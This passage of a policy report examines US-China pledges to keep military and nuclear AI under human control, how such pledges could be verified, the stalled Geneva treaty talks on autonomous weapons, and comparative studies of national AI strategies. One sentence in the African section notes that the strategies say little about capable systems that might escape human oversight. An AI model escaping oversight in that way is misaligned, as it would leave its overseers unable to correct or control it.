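- No human intervenes or exercises control during the whole process.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
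- It kills regardless of conditions, targets and circumstances.
- It can learn and expand its own abilities beyond what people expect.

A weapon with all five characteristics on the Chinese list would be close to useless to the army that owned it. If a weapon is unacceptable only when it has all five, a drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch is acceptable. The American directive and the Chinese list therefore allow much the same weapons, although the Pentagon writes of "judgment" and Beijing of "control".

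### How anyone would check

Arms control usually depends on counting physical objects. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, let each side make up to 18 inspections a year, and satellites could watch the missile silos between inspections. Software is much harder to inspect. An update could allow a drone that needed human approval to fire on its own, and the drone would look the same in a photograph.

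To verify the Lima promise or the Shenzhen understanding, the two countries would need at least the following:

1. An agreed list of decisions that require a human, and what that human must do.
2. A record of each decision, with the person, the time and the information on the screen.
3. A way to show that nobody altered the record afterwards.
4. Someone whom both sides would allow to examine it.

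The third item is the easiest. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that an army keep its records secret but publish a short digital fingerprint of each one. If a rival later disputed an attack, the army could release the record, and anybody could check it against the fingerprint. A record might also show that an officer approved 80 strikes in an hour, which would be strong evidence of how much control the officer had, though it couldn't show what the officer was thinking.

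The fourth item is the main obstacle, above all for nuclear weapons. A country that explained exactly how its launch orders travel would help an enemy block them. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly offered any inspection, and the incident channel would only let one side ask the other what happened.

### Geneva: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

While Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were trying to start treaty negotiations. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. They last banned a weapon in 1995, when they outlawed lasers designed to blind people permanently.

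An expert group adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September. Its draft rules included "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. The phrase combines the American term "judgment" with "control", which many other governments want.

Most governments at the November conference wanted a binding treaty. Jurist's count, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, was 98 states in favour or open to one (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how their proposal fell apart. Løvold favours a treaty and is scathing about the result, but gives the wording at each stage:

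| When | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", which nobody could quite explain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal status left open |
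| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with the prohibitions and restrictions gone |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" in any form, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write its text, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Red Cross regretted this outcome. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended it as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, Jurist reports.

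The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). It was still Friday in Washington, where Bessent had praised the agreement to keep humans involved that day. The two American positions are consistent. The administration accepts a spoken understanding about military AI but resists a treaty, just as it accepts promises from AI companies but resists regulation. It could have shown in Geneva that it wanted more than a spoken understanding, but it chose not to.

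### Does a narrow promise hold better?

The Lima promise is narrow, but it is clearer than the central sentence of the September appeal because it identifies a decision and, in practice, the two leaders who would make it. When the two governments moved from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general, the American wording weakened from "control" to "involved". This may be a coincidence, since a different president was in office and Bessent was speaking off the cuff. It is also what one would expect, because it is easier for an army to give up a machine it never wanted than one it already uses.

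The main reason for doubting the Lima promise is that neither leader has any evident wish to hand a nuclear launch to software, so they gave up almost nothing by making it. The promise would start to matter if fear of a surprise attack pushed either country towards a faster, more automatic response. The Pentagon believes that China is building the means to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before incoming missiles land, which would leave very little time for a human to think.

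Earlier commitments without legal force have had mixed results. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through parallel pledges, without a treaty or inspections. American officials later accused Russia of not fully carrying out its pledges. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye then reported far fewer Chinese intrusions, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was accusing China of breaking it.

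Both pledges were about as narrow as the Lima promise, and both seem to have influenced behaviour for a while. But outsiders could see that missiles had been withdrawn, and companies could find intruders in their networks. The Lima promise is easier to understand because it is narrow, but it is not much easier to enforce, since a breach might become visible only after a launch.

### Framing and score

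All three statements combine the human supremacy framing with open national rivalry. The wording is both American and Chinese, which is unusual for Washington. The table includes the Pentagon's directive for comparison.

| Commitment | Specific duty? | Named party? | Legal force? | Date, budget or threshold? | Consequence? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, control: keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
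| Shenzhen, control: involve humans in military decisions | No | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| All three meetings, evaluation: none | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Washington, oversight: open a channel for AI incidents | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| US directive, control: senior officials approve autonomous weapons twice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |

The two countries together score 2 for control, 0 for evaluation and 2 for oversight. Shenzhen's single point depends on Bessent's account, and a coder who required Chinese confirmation would score it 0. The directive gets its point for legal force because it binds Pentagon staff, although a defence secretary could rewrite it without the consent of Congress or Beijing.

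## What studies of many national strategies found

Eight cases are too few to show a general pattern, and these eight over-represent governments that host frontier AI developers, test their models or hold summits on frontier AI. Other researchers have compared dozens of strategies at a time, but most analysed only the texts, so their results are better evidence of how governments write about AI than of the effects of that writing.

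### The phrase that 68 of 74 strategies share

Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 strategies published between 2017 and 2025, marking each goal, approach and principle as present or absent. "Ethical AI use" is a principle in 68 of them (92%).

A phrase this common can explain little of the difference between countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 37 of the 74 strategies led to a binding AI law and 37 did not. Someone who guessed "law" for every strategy would get 37 right. The last column shows the most they could get right if they also knew whether each strategy contains a given item.

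| Item | Coded as | Strategies | Best possible score out of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 (96%) | 40 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 (92%) | 43 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 (80%) | 52 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 (31%) | 60 |
| National security | Goal | 15 (20%) | 52 |

Ethical AI use would be most informative if none of the six strategies without it led to a law. The guesser would then get those six right, but the other 68 would still be nearly a coin toss, since 37 led to laws and 31 did not, for a total score of 43. Human rights could be far more informative, because the guesser would score 60 if all 23 strategies with that goal led to laws. These are the highest possible scores, and the real score for any item could be as low as 37.

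A phrase that every government uses may still affect policy. If talk of ethical AI made every government slightly stricter, a comparison between countries would miss the effect, because there would be no government without the phrase to compare them with. Finding the effect would require comparing the same governments before and after they adopted the phrase.

The label is also very broad. It covers ten narrower items, from privacy to explainability, so two strategies can both count as ethical but have little in common. Respect for human dignity and the inclusion of diverse groups each appear in fewer than 35 strategies. The low count for human rights includes only strategies that make rights a goal. Faveri and Bhasin have a separate item for strategies that treat rights as a principle.

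Their codebook has an item for "human-centric" but none for human control, human oversight or tests for dangerous abilities. It therefore can't be used to count the governments that put humans in command of AI, or to tell whether they acted on it. Its closest item to a binding commitment is a focus on legislation and regulation, which fewer than 30 strategies list among their approaches. So at least 39 strategies endorse ethical AI without that focus. This would be expected if ethical wording were a substitute for law, but it could also have innocent explanations. A German ministry, for example, had little reason to plan a law that the EU was already writing.

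### Four clusters with an EU member in each

In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers tested whether national AI strategies fit the three models commentators often describe: American innovation, European regulation and Chinese state direction. They scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate) and grouped countries with similar profiles. They found four clusters, none of which matches any of the three models.

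The table lists some members of each cluster and adds the commitment scores from earlier sections. All EU members get the EU's scores because the AI Act binds them.

| Cluster | Some of its members | Scores for control, evaluation and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, with climate and data | United States, UK, Brazil, Bangladesh, Italy, Sweden | US federal government 2, 2, 2; UK 1, 3, 1; EU members 4, 5, 5 |
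| Balanced, with ethics and regulation | South Korea, Canada, Saudi Arabia, France, Germany | South Korea 4, 5, 5; Canada 1, 2, 2; EU members 4, 5, 5 |
| Balanced, with economic and public-sector themes | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Greece | China 2, 2, 2; Japan 1, 2, 3; Singapore 2, 2, 2; EU members 4, 5, 5 |
| Little on any theme | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates | EU members 4, 5, 5 |

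A country's cluster is a poor guide to its rules on advanced AI. Canada and South Korea are both in a cluster that leans towards ethics and regulation, but Canada relies on a voluntary code while South Korea has a law with fines. Italy and the United States share another cluster, but the United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, which is law in Italy. But none of the eight themes is about who commands AI, so grouping countries by human supremacy, stewardship and coexistence might predict their rules better.

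The results also depend on which document researchers choose to represent a country. Antoine and Chalmers used America's 2025 Action Plan, and they note that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map.

An older study, *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, used topic modelling, in which software finds words that tend to appear together, and found three themes in every strategy: development, control and promotion. EU countries emphasised control, meaning regulation by the state, while the UK, the US and Ireland emphasised promotion and left the lead to private companies. Antoine and Chalmers, by contrast, found EU countries in all four clusters. Both results may be right for their documents and methods, but the difference between them is a reason to be wary of claims about "the European approach" that rest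 on word patterns. A George Mason University team, GMU AI Strategies, applied similar software to 213 documents from 54 countries and found varying mixes of similar elements but no grand strategy.

Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* rated 34 strategies as high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management. Only three pairs of countries had identical profiles: Belgium and the UK, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. In each pair, the AI Act is now law in only one country because only one belongs to the EU, a difference the ratings did not reflect. The United States rated high on all six attributes and Canada low on all six, although both governments ended up relying on voluntary promises from developers.

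### Do the goals come with tools?

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* comes closer to addressing commitments, because it compares each strategy's goals with the tools it proposes. Two coders rated the link between each goal and each tool from 1 to 3. For example, a strategy scores 1 if it only mentions fairness and regulation, and 3 if it explains how the regulation will produce fairness.

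Economic goals had the best support from policy tools. Competitiveness was a goal in 95% of the strategies, and 85% explicitly tied it to research funding. Ethical AI was a goal in 85%, and 68% tied it to regulation. Still, the most common mismatch between goals and tools involved ethics, which many strategies endorsed while proposing only a vague tool or none.

These percentages are rough at best. The study lists 20 strategies, so any share of them must be a multiple of 5%, which makes 68% impossible. Its sample supposedly runs to 2025, but the newest document on the list is from 2021. The general finding is plausible because it agrees with Faveri and Bhasin, who used a larger sample and a simpler method.

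A strategy can match its tools perfectly to its goals without being strict, because a government that promises little can easily find a tool for each promise. The four most coherent strategies, meaning those whose tools best matched their goals, were from Finland, Canada, the UK and Germany. Canada's 2017 strategy concentrated on scientific excellence and funded a research institute to pursue it. This made the strategy very coherent, but it placed no duty on anyone who builds a dangerous model.

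Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared 117 policy documents with each country's place in the AI supply chain, which they divide into 14 layers and 137 elements. The documents came from most of 47 countries and territories, plus the EU and the OECD. They found that policies tend to name familiar end products, such as language models, and overlook the materials, chip packaging and networking hardware behind them. They also found that, in some countries, the parts of the supply chain the government holds differ from those its policy names.

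This affects commitments because a government needs some power over a company to enforce a duty on it. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, and four of the activities take place in Vietnam. A rule on factories would therefore cover more activities in Vietnam, and a rule on head offices would cover more companies in Switzerland, whatever either country's strategy says about people and machines. Liu and Turobov add that neither hosting an activity nor being a company's home country is enough to give a government control.

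### What the drafters were trying to do

Close readings cover fewer countries but say more about why governments choose their words. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, studied 14 documents from the United States, China, France and Germany, and found the same story in all four countries:

1. AI is a historic upheaval that will come whatever anyone does.
2. The country must adopt it, because rivals will and because society needs it.
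3. Nobody knows whether the result will be good or bad.
4. National leaders must therefore take charge.

As they point out, the last step contradicts the first. If nobody can stop AI or change its course, a leader can do little. The contradiction is still useful to politicians, because it lets them describe an emergency and offer a leader to deal with it.

The four countries used this story to support very different visions. Germany wanted AI for its manufacturers within an ethical framework, France presented it as a cause for humanity, and the first Trump administration described it as a triumph of American workers and free markets. China saw AI as a means of monitoring society and keeping it stable. Because the countries shared the story, it can't explain why they later adopted different rules. Their different visions might, although France and Germany now apply the same AI Act despite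 theirs.

Bareis and Katzenbach argue that strategies help bring about the future they describe, because governments back them with money. Once laboratories and companies depend on that money, the government is under pressure to deliver and changing course becomes harder, which they call lock-in. They didn't track any spending, and four hand-picked countries can't establish a general rule. But two cases from earlier sections fit the argument. Britain's AI institute had staff and a budget, and it kept testing models for loss of control after ministers took "safety" out of its name. Biden's requirement that companies report safety tests had no comparable organisation behind it, and Trump revoked it on his first day.

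Other close readings examine the role that strategies give to people. In 2022, Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma found that major strategies were driven mostly by technology and paid much less attention to how people would use and live with it. The Living Library's *The political imaginary of national AI strategies* summarises an analysis of strategies that keep a human-centric approach but treat citizens as suppliers of data. Citizens appear in these strategies as independent owners of their data, but governments expect them to share it for the common good.

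For *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (2026), Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler analysed 22 strategies from 21 European countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020 and totalling 1,068 pages. One of the three also sat on three national drafting committees over six months, and the team interviewed three policy experts who had worked on strategies.

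Studies have found that national AI strategies use emotion to move readers towards action. The strategies first attach values to AI, typically by insisting that it should assist people and not the reverse. They then make it feel familiar and national. Germany's strategy promotes "AI made in Germany", and the Czech strategy mentions that a Czech writer coined the word "robot". Finally, they appeal to both hope and fear. Belgium's strategy promises that AI will give people more time for family and creativity, then warns that the country risks falling behind.

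The interviews suggest two ways that framing and commitments could be linked. One adviser said that the drafters kept the goals very general because they wanted "something like a political mandate for action", which later policies could draw on. Another recalled a country where the president had imposed the rhetoric. The first account supports the idea that framing helps bring about later commitments. The second suggests that both have a common cause, since a president who can dictate a strategy's wording can often dictate what the ministries do next.

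This is weak evidence, because three people who helped to write strategies have good reason to consider them important. Bucher and colleagues also say they didn't trace any effect on readers' behaviour. Still, the interviews show that at least some drafters expected their words to have consequences.

### African governments

Samples of this kind usually favour rich countries and documents in English. Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 strategies in other languages and 10 that they couldn't obtain. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) fills part of the gap. It covers strategies or policy frameworks from the African Union and 13 African countries, including Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Morocco and Senegal, which are missing from the larger sample. It also covers 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from the Union and ten countries.

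Each strategy got a rating for tone, for its emphasis on development, for its attention to safety and for institutional depth, meaning how specific it is about implementation, monitoring and enforcement. All 14 put a high emphasis on development. Sorting their other ratings by tone gives this result:

| Tone | Strategies | At least medium attention to safety | "Substantive" institutional depth |
|---|---|---|---|
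| Enthusiastic: AI as an opportunity | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Instrumental: AI as a tool that needs management | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Cautious: AI as a field that needs restraint | 2 | 2 | 2 |

More cautious strategies paid more attention to risk, but they weren't more specific about institutions. Thirteen of the 14 strategies got the same depth rating, so the rating, like the phrase "ethical AI", does little to distinguish them. Iluobe and Selvan also warn that these documents tend to promise more than governments can carry out soon.

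The texts mostly cover risks that regulators already know, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and privacy breaches. They say little about the concentration of power or about more capable systems that might escape human oversight, so they hardly address who commands AI. One explanation is that governments short of electricity and hospitals treat AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan partly accept this but reply that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already doing harm in Africa.

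Borrowing may also explain some of the similarity. Faveri and Bhasin found that African strategies follow their regional model more closely than European or Nordic-Baltic strategies follow theirs. They suspect that governments with few AI specialists used the African Union's text as a template. If so, the wording is weaker evidence of what each government thinks.

A country's framing can also change with the audience. Ethiopia's strategy rates medium-high on safety, while its public statements rate low. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

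The ratings of public statements were consistent with one later event. Iluobe and Selvan classed three of the ten countries, Kenya, Morocco and South Africa, as "governance advocates". Kenya and South Africa then became the only African countries to sign the September appeal for human control of AI at its launch. Two countries picked at random from the ten would both be advocates only one time in 15. However, the sample is tiny, and such patterns are easy to find afterwards. The result suggests that cautious statements lead to more cautious statements, but not that they lead to binding duties, since the appeal creates none.

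### Following the words into law

Evidence from another field suggests that shared language is a weak guide to policy. Faveri and Bhasin compare their results with research by Howlett and Rayner (2006) on how European governments manage natural resources. Those governments agreed on broad aims and used the same language of sustainability, but chose completely different policy instruments. The AI strategies seem to follow a similar pattern, since nearly all of them address ethics but they agree far less on regulation.

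Climate research has a better design for testing effects, though it examines laws rather than wording. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) tracked climate laws and emissions in 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. Each new law was associated with a fall in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output of 0.78% in the first three years and 1.79% after that. Acts of parliament and countries with a strong rule of law accounted for most of the effect. This supports giving legal force its own point in the commitment score. It is also a reason to be cautious about national AI strategies, since few of them are acts of parliament.

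None of the AI studies described here examines the laws, budgets or enforcement that followed the strategies. *The quest for national AI success across the globe* comes closest. It grouped the strategies of 34 countries and linked the groups to national AI performance, but strong performance doesn't show whether a country requires its AI companies to keep their products under control.

A proper test would code each strategy for whether it puts humans in command, then record the duties the government placed on developers over the next few years. Ninety-five countries have a strategy, but all 27 EU members are among them and share one AI law, so they would count almost as a single case. That leaves about 69 cases, and few of those governments have passed a general AI law whose origins anyone could study.
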